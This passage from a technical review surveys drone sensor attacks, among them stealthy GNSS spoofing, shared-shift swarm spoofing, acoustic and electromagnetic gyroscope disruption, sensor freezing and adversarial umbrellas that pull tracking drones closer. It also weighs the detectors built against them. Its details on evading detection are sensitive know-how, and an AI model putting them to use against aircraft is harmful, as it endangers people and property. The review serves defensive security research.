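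A drift of 0.1 m/s shifts the innovation by only 0.2 m. The average |r| rises from 0.80 to 0.82, which is still below b, so the score does not accumulate. The test limits the harm, but the attacker can still move the estimate 60 m in ten minutes.

A smaller b would catch slower drifts, but b has to stay above 0.8, or noise alone will drive the score upwards. With b = 0.81, a drift of 0.1 m/s would take over two minutes to raise an alarm, while noise would cause a false alarm every minute or two. With b = 1, a rough calculation gives one false alarm in several hours of flight. Both false-alarm rates assume that errors in successive readings are independent, but a signal reflected from a building can shift the position the same way for many seconds, which looks like the start of an attack.

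### Attacks that follow the estimate

An attacker can also try to keep the innovation small by predicting what the filter expects. At White Sands, the attacker had to know the aircraft's true position. Jung and Yoon (2025) point out in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* that the filter's estimated position matters more than the true one for evading the check, and that the attacker partly controls this estimate. Each accepted reading pulls it towards the false position.

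The proposed attack uses a spoofing device with its own IMU, attached to the target. The device starts from the real GPS position and uses its IMU to predict how the vehicle moves. It then corrects its prediction in the same way that the target's filter corrects its estimate after accepting a false reading. It adds a small displacement, transmits the result and repeats the cycle.

Jung and Yoon tested this on two Pixhawk controllers running PX4, one as the attacker and one as the target, which moved together. The attacking controller sent its false GPS values over a telemetry radio link, in modified messages that the target accepted as GPS data. They compared three methods:

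- A constant false position raised the test ratio when the target moved, but never above 1, because the estimate kept converging on the false value.
- A position calculated from the attacker's IMU alone followed the target at first. Its errors then accumulated, and the test ratio rose far above 1.
- With the feedback step, the test ratio never exceeded 0.014. It stayed below 0.5 even when the attacker added a large position error.

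The second result shows that the attacker has to copy the target's movement and also model how its own false readings have changed the estimate.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than evasion of all IMU-based detection. It skipped the radio part of an attack and assumed that someone could attach a device to the vehicle. Jung and Yoon also report a low cumulative sum for the feedback method, but they compute it as a plain running sum of signed errors with no allowance b, so positive and negative errors cancel.

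The false data may also have matched the filter's predictions too closely. If the gate was 5, a test ratio of 0.014 corresponds to an innovation of about 0.6 standard deviations. More than half of genuine readings should exceed that if the filter's noise settings are accurate. A detector could therefore look for innovations that are too small, though an attacker could respond by adding noise.

Kim and colleagues use machine learning to find false sensor values that move the aircraft without causing large innovations. They train one neural network to imitate the state estimator from recorded inputs and outputs, then train a second to produce the false values. They argue that estimators are "learnable" because designers make them predictable, so that a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount. This limit makes the filter easier for engineers to analyse and for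 a network to copy.

The study simulated three missions with PX4 (circling, flying a triangle and holding position) and repeated each experiment ten times. It tested eight patterns of false data. Two came from the study's own method, and the other six were constant, random or slowly growing errors in position or velocity. PX4's default check flagged none of the eight on any mission. The six simple patterns moved the aircraft by less than 3 m, while the network that pushed it in a chosen direction moved it about 24 m on the circle and 11 m on the triangle.

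Kim and colleagues got better results with a tighter detector, whose limits they set separately for each mission from the innovations in normal flights. It caught the constant and random patterns, as well as a slowly growing position error once the error exceeded about 0.1 m. The learned attack still went undetected on the circle and triangle missions, but the detector caught it in at least one run of the holding mission, after an average of about 9 m, because a hovering aircraft makes few estimation errors that could mask an attack.

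The limits in this detector are too tight for ordinary use. Kim and colleagues set them by discarding readings more than two standard deviations from the mean and keeping the central 95% of the rest. If the noise is normally distributed, about 9% of genuine readings would fall outside these limits, or roughly one every two seconds at five readings a second. The study therefore shows that a test can be stricter than the default gate, but not how strict it can be and still be usable.

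The attacker in this study also needs more access than a radio spoofer has, because the method reads the filter's inputs and replaces sensor values inside the flight software. Kim and colleagues repeated the attack on a real drone indoors, with a motion-capture system in place of GNSS, after training on about an hour of flight data. Against SAVIOR, a detector that models the aircraft's dynamics, the attack achieved up to 2.5 m.

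### What the proof of stealth covers

*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* supports its claim of evading any detector with a mathematical proof. The attack is simple and needs no knowledge of the aircraft's software. The attacker subtracts an offset from the GPS position that grows at a constant speed C:

false position = true position − C × time

Suppose the drone should hover and C is 5 cm/s towards the east. The autopilot flies east at 5 cm/s to cancel the apparent movement, so the GPS reports a steady hover. The accelerometers measure no horizontal acceleration because the speed is constant, so both sensors give the same readings as in a real hover. The readings differ only at the start of the attack, while the aircraft accelerates to 5 cm/s.

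The proof requires the control system to be incrementally exponentially stable, meaning that if two copies of the system start in slightly different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. Here the two copies are the aircraft without an attack and the motion that the falsified readings describe, and they initially differ only by the speed C. Because this difference shrinks exponentially, the total evidence available to a detector has an upper limit proportional to C², no matter how long the attack lasts. The displacement, however, keeps growing without limit.

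In this proof, an attack is "stealthy" if no detector's detection probability exceeds its false-alarm probability by more than a chosen margin ε. The theorem establishes that a small enough C exists for any ε, but not that any particular speed is undetectable. That depends on the aircraft's noise and on how fast its control system settles.

The proof also covers only detectors that use the IMU and GPS position. A downward-facing camera would detect the drone's motion. The equations leave out air resistance, though at 5 cm/s its effect would be hard to distinguish from a slight change in the wind.

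The paper tests the attack in a Matlab simulation, where a quadcopter flies around a square with 100 m sides. With C at 0.05 m/s, the aircraft finished 10 m from its intended endpoint. Over 5,000 runs, a cumulative-sum detector and a chi-squared detector, both with a false-alarm probability of 0.001, raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it.

### Why a swarm can agree on the wrong position

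Comparing GNSS positions with radio distances between drones exposes an attacker who gives every receiver the same position, but it fails if the attacker shifts every drone by the same amount. If two drones at 0 m and 5 m report positions of 10 m and 15 m, the distance between them is still 5 m. For any shared shift c:

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

A detector that uses only differences between positions and measured distances cannot find the shared shift c, however many drones take part. The shift changes every drone's position by the same amount, so their agreement is no evidence against it.

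Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulate spoofing that shifts a swarm's reported positions while preserving its formation. An existing method that checks reported positions against measured distances flagged 1 of 60 attacks, fewer than its 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance. A simpler distance check did little better than guessing. They cite earlier analysis showing that one transmitter can preserve a formation exactly for up to nine receivers. A larger swarm requires several coordinated transmitters, which is harder, and they treat an exact shift on that scale as an idealised attack.

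They also ran eight simulated drones with ArduPilot's real filter and flight controller. A shared drift of 20 cm/s moved all eight by about 10 m. None of ArduPilot's built-in glitch or failsafe checks raised an alarm in any of the 20 runs.

The remedy is a position reference from outside GNSS, which Park and Yoo call an anchor, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known positions. A single anchored drone is enough to reveal a shared shift. With at least three trustworthy anchors not in a straight line, software can also calculate the other drones' true positions. In the eight-drone simulation with four anchors, the median position error for the remaining drones was 0.39 m.

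An anchor's own errors set a new lower limit on the speed of the attacks it can reveal. If the anchor's position can drift at a rate γ, the detector has to tolerate that much disagreement without raising an alarm. In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides another γ of it. The attack therefore has to exceed about 2γ to be detected, and somewhat more if it begins partway through the observation period. Park and Yoo measured a minimum detectable speed of 2.66γ + 1.3 cm/s when the attack started a quarter of the way through. With an anchor that drifts at 1 cm/s, the detector would then miss attacks slower than about 4 cm/s.

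### How slow a drift has to be

Park and Yoo also tested whether a single drone could detect the drift without an anchor. After the flight, their monitor smooths the absolute values of the recorded position innovations, takes the highest value that persists, and compares it with a threshold derived from flights without an attack. It detected the attack in all 20 runs at each drift speed tested (2, 5, 10 and 20 cm/s). In a further test with slower drifts, it detected 10 of 10 attacks at 1 cm/s, but only 1 of 10 each at 0.5 and 0.25 cm/s.

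This contradicts a broad claim that slow drift evades detection. The monitor needed no extra sensor and used innovations that ArduPilot's filter already calculates. At 20 cm/s, the monitor detected every attack and the built-in checks detected none, so at that speed the innovations contained evidence of the attacks that the gate missed.

The comparison is less clear at 5 cm/s, where the Matlab detectors did no better than their false-alarm rates but Park and Yoo's monitor caught every attack. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't specify a speed, and the two simulations used different filters, noise and detectors. The difference may also come from how the simulations treated velocity. Park and Yoo created the drift with the simulator's GPS glitch setting. If that setting changes only the position, the velocity readings stay correct and conflict with the drift throughout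 the attack. An attacker who also falsifies velocity would remove this conflict and might escape the monitor at higher drift speeds.

False alarms are the main weakness of the monitor's result. The monitor gave a false alarm in 1 of 10 clean runs, against a target of 5%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the clean runs lasted 90 seconds, like the main attack runs, one false alarm in ten would mean one every 15 minutes of flight, which is too often for an autopilot to land each time. At 0.5 cm/s and below, the detection rate was the same as the false alarm rate, 1 in 10, so the monitor performed no better than chance at those speeds.

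Slow attacks would probably be harder to detect with real receivers. PX4 gives 0.01 m/s as a typical drift rate for the GNSS position of a stationary aircraft, measured over ten seconds, which equals the slowest attack that the monitor reliably caught. Observing for longer could help separate the two, because genuine drift changes direction over time while an attack can continue in one direction. But it would also give the attacker more time. None of these studies tested such a monitor on a real aircraft under radio spoofing.

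There is therefore strong evidence that slow drift passes the standard gates, but much weaker evidence that it passes a detector tuned to find it. The harm that undetected drift can do depends on the length of the flight and the space around the aircraft. A drift of 0.5 cm/s adds up to 3 m in ten minutes, which matters little over an open field but could cause a collision if the aircraft is flying between buildings. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied drones whose navigation software combines a depth image with the estimated direction and distance to the destination. They report that an attacker can disrupt obstacle avoidance even with false positions that PX4's check accepts.

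## Attacks on inertial sensors and detectors that model the aircraft's motion

A false IMU reading is harder to reject than a false GNSS reading, because the IMU supplies the prediction that the other sensors are tested against. The aircraft also has less time to respond. A false position can lead a drone off course over several minutes, while false gyroscope readings can overturn it in a fraction of a second. One defence is to predict the aircraft's motion from its motors instead, and test the IMU against that prediction.

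### How a false IMU reading spreads

Suppose an attack adds a false rotation of 10 degrees a second to a hovering drone's gyroscope reading for half a second. The filter's attitude estimate is then wrong by 5 degrees. The autopilot tilts the drone 5 degrees the other way to level it, and the drone accelerates sideways at about 0.86 m/s². The filter predicts no sideways movement because its attitude estimate shows the drone as level.

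After about 1.2 seconds, the true velocity differs from the prediction by 1 m/s. With a GNSS velocity error of 0.2 m/s and a gate of 5, the filter starts to reject GNSS velocity at this difference, although the GNSS is right and the prediction is wrong. In practice, earlier GNSS readings would correct part of the attitude error, so the drone might recover from such a brief disturbance. A continuing attack can add errors faster than a few GNSS readings a second can remove them.

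False gyroscope data also reach the motors by a more direct route. A multicopter (a drone with several rotors) has to adjust its rotor speeds constantly to stay level. The flight controller compares the rotation it wants with the rotation the gyroscope measures, and calculates a correction from the difference e:

correction = P × e + I × (sum of past e) + D × (change in e)

The PID controller's P, I and D settings are fixed. If the gyroscope falsely measures a fast roll to the left, the controller rolls the drone to the right. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, fed fluctuating gyroscope values into a PX4 simulation and found that the values reached the controller unfiltered and that the EKF's attitude estimate amplified the fluctuations. A better innovation test for GNSS would not have helped, because the gyroscope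 values bypass it.

### Acoustic experiments on gyroscopes

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) showed that sound can crash a drone by disturbing its gyroscope. Small drones use MEMS gyroscopes, which are chips containing a tiny mass that vibrates continuously. When the chip rotates, the mass deflects sideways, and the chip measures the rotation from this deflection. Sound at the structure's natural frequency can also deflect the mass, so a stationary chip gives readings as if it were shaking.

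Son and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers and found that seven resonated. Noise in their readings increased by up to 31 times on the worst-affected axis. The other eight types were not necessarily immune, because the datasheets for five of them listed resonant frequencies that the tests did not find. The researchers suggest that their frequency steps may have been too coarse.

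They then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. The first, which ran the open-source flight controller MultiWii, lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its recorded rotor commands swung between their minimum and maximum while the sound was on, and the drone regained control when the sound stopped. The second ran ArduPilot and was unaffected.

Son and colleagues attribute the second result to the magnetometer. Only the gyroscope's vertical axis resonated on that drone, so the false readings concerned heading, which the magnetometer also senses. The experiment does not isolate the magnetometer's contribution, so it does not establish that one modality compensated for another. A false heading turns a multicopter without tipping it over, so the drone might have stayed in the air without the magnetometer. The two drones also had different gyroscopes and software.

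These trials used a loudspeaker attached to the drone. Son and colleagues calculated how far away a more powerful source might work, but did not demonstrate an attack on a drone flying past. Jang and colleagues report that even inexpensive plastic shielding can block the sound.

Another possible defence is to filter the resonance out of the readings with software. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same institute, studied how a drone could recover from acoustic attacks. However, filtering fails if the false signal drives the sensor to the end of its range, because the reading then no longer contains the true rotation.

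### Electromagnetic experiments

Jang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to change the digital signals travelling from the sensors to the flight controller's processor, so the processor received corrupted values even though the sensors themselves worked. The attack affected the gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer together, and it did not depend on the sensors' make or model.

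In the PX4 simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 m hit the ground 1.07 seconds after the attack began. An object dropped from that height takes the same time, so the drone had in effect lost all useful lift.

The physical test used a MultiWii drone on a frame that let it hover and rotate without crashing. The IMU readings fluctuated as soon as the interference began, some rotors briefly stopped, and the drone flipped over. To check that the interference acted through the IMU, the researchers repeated the test with the motors off. The rotor commands still fluctuated, although the pilot's commands did not change.

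The evidence is weaker for commercial drones in open flight. Jang and colleagues corrupted IMU data on Pixhawk and DJI flight-controller boards, but did not run a long-range test outdoors, which would have needed very high power and government permission. According to a supplementary page, *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, they also could not easily test such drones hovering indoors, because the shielded chamber required for the experiment blocked GPS. The Pixhawk drone could not hover without GPS, and the DJI drone could do so only at a height of at least 15 m.

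### Why a spare IMU can fail at the same time

Many autopilots carry two or three IMUs in case one breaks. If each of three IMUs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on about three flights in a million. That calculation does not apply to an attack that reaches all three, because the failures are then no longer independent.

Son and colleagues tested 12 chips of one gyroscope model and found that, despite slight manufacturing variation, all 12 resonated within the same narrow band. A sound that disturbs one IMU is therefore likely to disturb an identical spare beside it. Such common causes have also produced matching failures in airliner sensors without any attacker.

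Voting would not restore a good reading. Suppose resonance makes each of three gyroscopes 20 times noisier than normal. If their errors are independent, their median is still about 13 times noisier than a healthy gyroscope. Their disagreement could show that something is wrong, but the software would have no correct value to use instead.

Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *MARS* that redundant IMUs are ineffective if they have the same physical characteristics and communication protocol. Using different IMU models may help against sound, because their resonant frequencies can differ. It helps less against electromagnetic interference, which can corrupt data from any sensor connected to the affected board.

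| Backup for the IMU | One chip breaks | Sound disturbs the main gyroscope | Interference corrupts data reaching the flight controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second IMU of the same model | Works | Probably fails too | Probably fails too |
| Second IMU of another model | Works | May still work | Probably fails if it uses the same board |
| Magnetometer | Works, for heading only | May still work, for heading only | Fails if the interference reaches its connection |
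| Rotor speeds and a motion model | Works | Should still work | Works only if the rotor-speed data arrive intact |

### Predicting motion from the rotors

A drone's rotors produce the forces that move it, so their speeds can be used to predict its motion. Fei, Tu and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Retrofitting of UAVs Against Cyber-Physical Attacks*, give a model for a four-rotor drone. In simplified form, the thrust of one rotor depends on the square of its speed ω:

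T = k ω²

The constant k depends mainly on the propeller. The total thrust and the tilt give the vertical acceleration:

vertical acceleration = (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄) × cos(tilt) / m − g

Here m is the drone's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A difference in thrust between the left and right sides makes the drone roll:

roll acceleration = L × (T_left − T_right) / J

L is the sideways distance from the centre to the rotors, and J is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the drone resists rotation. These equations leave out air resistance and some smaller effects.

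A detector compares the predicted motion with the IMU's reading. The difference, or residual, is used in the same way as the innovation, but the prediction no longer comes from the IMU. If the gyroscope measures a violent roll while the rotors on both sides produce equal thrust, the mismatch suggests that the gyroscope's reading may be wrong.

The prediction is very sensitive to small errors. For example, a drone with a mass of 1.5 kg, rotors 0.2 m to each side and a moment of inertia of 0.02 kg m² needs about 7.4 N of thrust on each side to hover. If the model overestimates the thrust on the left by 1% and underestimates it on the right by 1%, it predicts a roll acceleration of 84 degrees per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the predicted roll rate is wrong by more than 8 degrees per second. The model therefore needs frequent correction from other sensors.

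The software can estimate rotor speeds from its motor commands or measure them with sensors on the rotors. Estimating them requires no extra hardware, but the estimate can be wrong because a rotor takes time to reach a new speed, and its speed for a given command falls as the battery discharges. A rotor-speed sensor avoids both problems, though it cannot detect a chipped propeller that produces less thrust at the same speed.

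Fei and colleagues built their detector, BlueBox, as a separate computer attached to a commercial quadcopter. BlueBox received data directly from the sensors, compared its own calculations with the flight controller's, and could take over the motors. They report that it identified and stopped five types of attack. For sensor attacks, however, they assumed that malicious software had changed the readings inside the flight controller and that the sensor hardware worked correctly. In a physical attack on the IMU, BlueBox would receive the same corrupted readings as the flight controller.

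### Control invariants and SAVIOR

Choi and colleagues proposed a detector based on control invariants in 2018. An invariant here is a relationship that holds during normal flight between the drone's state, its control inputs and its next state. In linear form:

next state = A × state + B × control input

A and B are matrices of constants. Engineers can estimate them from recorded flights by finding the values that best reproduce the motion, a method called system identification. This avoids having to measure each propeller and moment of inertia separately.

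The detector adds up the differences between predicted and measured states over a window of readings, which Jang and colleagues give as 80 samples long. A designer can set the alarm threshold slightly above the largest total seen in normal flights. For instance, if the average roll-rate error over a window never exceeds 2 degrees a second in those flights, the total never exceeds 160, and a threshold just above that avoids false alarms in similar conditions.

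A false roll rate of 50 degrees a second would exceed this threshold after four samples if the software checked the total after each one. A false rate of half a degree a second would usually stay below the threshold, but if left uncorrected, it would change the estimated attitude by 30 degrees in a minute.

SAVIOR, which Quinonez and colleagues presented in 2020, uses a nonlinear model in an additional EKF. This improves on a linear model when the drone tilts. At a tilt of 5 degrees, almost all the thrust still acts upwards, but at 30 degrees the upward part falls by 13%. A linear model that ignored this loss would overestimate climb acceleration by about 1.3 m/s². SAVIOR adds up its residuals with the cumulative-sum test. A more accurate model permits a smaller allowance for normal errors, which leaves less room for an attack.

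Jang and colleagues argue that both SAVIOR and the control-invariant detector are too slow to stop electromagnetic interference. They calculate that SAVIOR needs an extra 0.2 seconds for its nonlinear prediction. They also give the response time of a related recovery method as 230 samples, or 0.575 seconds, which implies 400 samples a second. At that rate, the control-invariant detector's 80-sample window also lasts 0.2 seconds. In their experiment, the rotor commands became erratic within 0.025 seconds.

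The comparison does not show how quickly a detector has to work, because a drone takes time to crash after its rotor commands become erratic. A drone in free fall drops only 0.2 m in 0.2 seconds, but a drone can also turn over in that time. If the left rotors of the example drone doubled their thrust and the right rotors stopped, the drone would roll 90 degrees in about 0.15 seconds, ignoring the time the motors take to change speed. Fluctuating interference would push it back and forth, so it might turn more slowly.

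Jang and colleagues base the argument on published response times and do not report running either detector during an attack. Even so, an alarm alone would not save the drone, because the flight controller also needs a trustworthy attitude estimate to recover. The recovery method they discuss needs accurate accelerometer data, which their interference corrupts along with the gyroscope data.

### MARS: flying without the IMU

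MARS addresses this by calculating a second attitude estimate without the IMU, using rotor-speed sensors and position, velocity and heading data. Meng and colleagues present it as both a detector and a way to keep flying after an alarm.

A multicopter accelerates sideways by tilting, so its horizontal acceleration reveals its tilt:

horizontal acceleration = g × tan(tilt)

If the drone's velocity changes by 0.5 m/s in half a second, its acceleration is 1 m/s² and its tilt is about 6 degrees. GNSS alone is too slow and noisy for this calculation. With an error of 0.2 m/s in each velocity reading, two readings taken 0.2 seconds apart give an acceleration error of about 1.4 m/s², or 8 degrees of tilt. MARS calculates thrust and torque from the rotor speeds between GNSS readings and merges the results with an EKF.

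During normal flight, the drone uses its IMU because this gives better control. MARS continuously compares the IMU's data with its own estimate and applies a cumulative-sum test over a sliding window. After an alarm, MARS stops using the IMU, suspends the mission and brings the drone close to a hover, because the thrust and torque calculation assumes a near-hover. The drone then resumes the mission using MARS's estimate.

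Meng and colleagues tested MARS in large-scale PX4 simulations and on real drones. They report that the drones survived attacks and completed their missions, and that the detector was faster and more accurate than earlier ones. This is evidence that a motion model can react in time. It works better here because MARS is already computing the replacement attitude when it detects an attack.

MARS still depends on its other sensors. Meng and colleagues say that sound and electromagnetic interference cannot compromise the rotor-speed sensors. This is plausible for sound, since these sensors use light or magnetism to count rotations. It is harder to accept in general for electromagnetic interference, because Jang and colleagues found that the flight-controller board itself could pick up the interference, and rotor-speed, GNSS and compass data all have to reach that board or another computer nearby.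 Jang and colleagues left the effect on other connections for future work.

MARS is also vulnerable to GNSS attacks, because an attacker who falsifies position and velocity would corrupt the reference that MARS uses to check the IMU. The accelerometers and rotor speeds might then agree with each other and disagree with the GNSS, but the software would need a rule for deciding which data to trust.

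### Wind, payload and model error

A drone has to lean into a steady wind to hover in place. Its horizontal acceleration is zero, so a model that ignores wind calculates that the drone is level. For a 1.5 kg drone with a drag area of 0.03 m², a 10 m/s wind exerts about 1.8 N, which the drone balances by tilting 7 degrees. A detector with a 5-degree limit would raise a false alarm. Raising the limit to 10 degrees would prevent this but let an attacker introduce a larger error undetected in calm weather.

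To include air resistance, a motion model needs the drone's velocity through the air, which most multicopters do not measure. Meng and colleagues calculate thrust and torque using velocity relative to the ground. The two velocities are the same only when there is no wind, so strong wind should make the estimate less accurate. A model can also estimate the wind during flight, but a slowly growing sensor error may then look like a change in the wind.

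Payload changes cause a similar problem. If a 1.5 kg drone picks up a 0.3 kg package, it needs 20% more thrust to hover. A model that still uses the old mass would predict an upward acceleration of almost 2 m/s² while the accelerometers and altimeter show a steady hover.

BlueBox estimates the drone's physical parameters within 30 seconds of take-off and treats a later change in them as a possible sign that somebody has attached an unauthorised payload. On a delivery drone, this rule would raise an alarm at every normal delivery unless the software knew when the drone released the package. Re-estimating the parameters continuously would avoid these alarms, but an attacker could then try to change a sensor reading gradually so that the model learns the wrong mass or thrust.

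These errors matter most for attacks that develop slowly. Acoustic and electromagnetic attacks produce large fluctuations that even a rough model should detect, though perhaps too late. But an attacker can carefully choose an error that stays within the uncertainty the detector must tolerate because of wind, payload and wear. The learned attack by Kim and colleagues moved a drone this way while SAVIOR was running.

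### When a sensor stops updating

Most models of sensor attacks assume that the attacker adds a false signal to every reading. Sensor deprivation, the subject of a 2024 study, instead prevents the flight controller from receiving new readings on time. In *CONFUSENSE*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues describe a later version that changes a sensor's settings so that the sensor updates more slowly or not at all. The effect can continue after the attacker moves out of range. However, the attacker needs a way to interfere with communication inside the drone, such as a compromised component or remote interference.

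The flight controller may then receive no data, a constant default value or the last genuine reading repeatedly. The repeated reading is hard to reject by its size because it was correct when the sensor produced it. If the data froze while a drone was rolling at 5 degrees a second, the controller would keep receiving that value and keep correcting a roll that might already have ended.

Missing data can also stop the check. Without new IMU data, ArduPilot's filter has no new prediction to compare with the other sensors' readings. Erba and colleagues found the attack could halt the filter and the control calculations that depend on it. They tested its effects on five hardware platforms and two control programs, and reported crashes and deviations of more than 30 m that existing anomaly detectors missed.

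Checking for repeated values is a simple way to detect frozen data, because genuine readings contain noise. In bench tests by Son and colleagues, one stationary gyroscope's readings varied by about 12 to 14 units on each axis. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, all three axes should repeat exactly only about once in 90,000 readings, so ten identical readings in a row would be strong evidence of a frozen sensor. The check has to use raw sensor data, since later processing can alter the values, and allow for software that reads the sensor more often than it updates. A sensor that updates more slowly instead of freezing would produce shorter runs of repeated values, which are easier to mistake for normal timing variations.

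### Testing sensors with deliberate movements

The detectors described so far rely on the drone's ordinary movements to reveal a conflict. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) proposes making extra movements to test the sensors. A false position generated from a model of the planned flight will not include a movement that the attacker did not expect.

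If a drone accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² for one second, its sideways velocity should change by 2 m/s. A false GNSS signal that follows the original flight plan would not show this change, and the 2 m/s difference is much larger than the simulated GNSS velocity error of 0.15 m/s.

The method divides the sensors into trusted and suspicious ones. It uses the trusted sensors and known limits on noise to calculate the set of readings that the suspicious sensors could produce if they were healthy. It represents this set as a zonotope, a geometric shape that makes such calculations efficient. It also calculates the set of readings that an attacker would be likely to produce, then chooses movements that separate the two sets. It detects an attack when a reading falls outside the healthy set.

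Tian and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation. They attacked GNSS and LiDAR together and treated the IMU and barometer as trustworthy. A standard detector raised no alarm. With the extra movements, the method detected the stronger attack on GNSS after 0.7 seconds and on LiDAR after 1.4 seconds. It detected the weaker attack on GNSS after 1.7 seconds and on LiDAR after 4.6 seconds. Each test lasted at most 5 seconds.

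The simulation allowed these movements to add accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in each direction, while the planned circular path required only about 0.13 m/s². A multicopter has to tilt about 11 degrees to accelerate horizontally at 2 m/s². Such movements may be acceptable over an open field but dangerous close to a building, and wind would make the drone's response harder to predict.

The simulation also gave the defender an unusually good reference. The simulated IMU measured velocity directly, with an error of 0.08 m/s that did not accumulate. A real IMU measures acceleration and rotation, so the velocity calculated from them drifts. The test period began when the attack did, because the simulated detector output already looked suspicious. In real use, the drone would need a reason to start testing, or it would have to make extra movements regularly, which would use more energy.

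Some attackers could also add the drone's deliberate movements to the false signal, either by tracking the drone or by using an attached device with its own IMU, like the one Jung and Yoon attached to their target. An attack that adds a slowly growing offset to the true GNSS position would also reflect each deliberate movement correctly, so checking the response to those movements alone would not reveal it.

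Deliberate movements might work well for detecting a frozen gyroscope. The autopilot could command a brief roll and check whether its reading changed, as long as the roll could be confirmed from another source, such as the rotor speeds. Tian and colleagues did not test this case because their method relied on the IMU to check the other sensors.

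## Camera attacks where no other sensor measures the same thing

A false position or rotation conflicts, at least in principle, with something else the aircraft measures or can calculate. But a camera also supplies information that no navigation sensor measures. If the software treats a patch of printed cloth as the person it should follow, no GNSS or IMU measurement will contradict it. Another sensor can often measure a distance or a speed, but few can confirm what an object is, so plausibility checks help less against errors of identification.

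### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that automatically follow a person. Police forces, border agencies and stalkers use this feature. The study, accepted for the 2026 NDSS security conference, included flights with three consumer models, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1.

The operator starts tracking by marking the person in one video frame. In each later frame, a neural network draws a box around the area that best matches the marked one and outputs a confidence score. The control software turns the drone or changes its height to keep the box centred, and flies it forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. The most common design never measures the distance to the person, so it keeps that distance constant only as long as the box fits the person.

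An attacker who can shrink the box can therefore make the drone approach. Xie and colleagues ordered umbrellas with adversarial patterns from an online printing service. The person opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, hiding at least the upper body. The network then tracks a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies forward until that part looks as large as the person did.

The drone stops at a distance that follows from the geometry of the camera:

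final distance = starting distance × r × (umbrella height / person's height)

Here r is the height of the false box as a fraction of the umbrella's height. With a 1 m umbrella, a 1.7 m person and r = 0.5, a drone that starts at 12 m stops at about 3.5 m. Elsewhere, the study measures r by area. Halving the area reduces the height by only about 30%, so the drone would stop further away.

A pattern with a constant r pulls the drone only to one distance. Bringing the drone all the way in requires r to keep falling as it approaches. Xie and colleagues achieved this by simulating the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and optimising one pattern for all of them. The resulting pattern consists of nested shapes, and the network tracks smaller parts of it as the camera gets closer and resolves more detail.

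### How often the attack worked

The first physical tests used a drone the team had built, with tracking networks whose inner workings they knew. For safety, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size. In seven trials per network, starting 6 to 12 m away, only the patterns designed for progressive pulling brought the drone within 0.5 m of the umbrella, and they did so every time.

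The study also reports a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, but some of the trials started closer than that. The drone was also hand-held, so momentum, wind and the flight controller could not affect the result. The 100% rates are therefore evidence about the tracking networks and the geometry, but not about how a drone would behave in flight.

The consumer drones did fly, ten times each:

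| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (a crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

With ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The attack also depended on one umbrella, whose pattern resembled a standing person. No other pattern deceived the manufacturers' tracking software, and the team did not know how that software worked. The successful pattern was not one of the progressive patterns, which worked much less well on networks other than the one they were designed for.

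There is good evidence that the pattern itself caused the approach. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests, and another printed umbrella of similar brightness also failed. During one attack, the DJI controller's screen showed the tracking box shrink onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s.

The reason the Mini 4 Pro never crashed is less clear. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on its tracking state. But a working obstacle sensor would also make a drone approach and then stop short, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

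### Checking the range

Some tracking software calculates the distance explicitly. For an object of known height:

range = focal length × object height / image height

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall appears 170 pixels high at 10 m and 85 pixels high at 20 m. If the software calculates range from the height of the bounding box, an adversarial pattern that halves that height makes it calculate 20 m for a person who is 10 m away.

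A laser rangefinder pointed at the person would still measure 10 m. If the height of the box normally varies by 5 pixels (one standard deviation), the range calculated from a height of 85 pixels is uncertain by about 1.2 m. With a gate of 5 standard deviations, the limit is 5.9 m. The disagreement of 10 m has a test ratio of 2.9, so the calculated range fails the check.

The check would only partly stop the attack. A drone set to stay 10 m away settles where the range estimated from the camera is 10 m. At that range the uncertainty is only 0.3 m and the check allows an error of about 1.5 m, so an attacker could pull the drone in to 8.5 m without failing the check. That is still far outside the 0.5 m at which Xie and colleagues count a crash.

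The laser has to hit the right object. A rangefinder that points down measures height above the ground, so it doesn't help. At 10 m, an aiming error of 2 degrees moves the beam 35 cm to the side, enough to miss a person and measure the background. In this attack, however, the false box lies inside the umbrella, so a laser aimed at the centre of the box would hit the umbrella and measure nearly the right distance.

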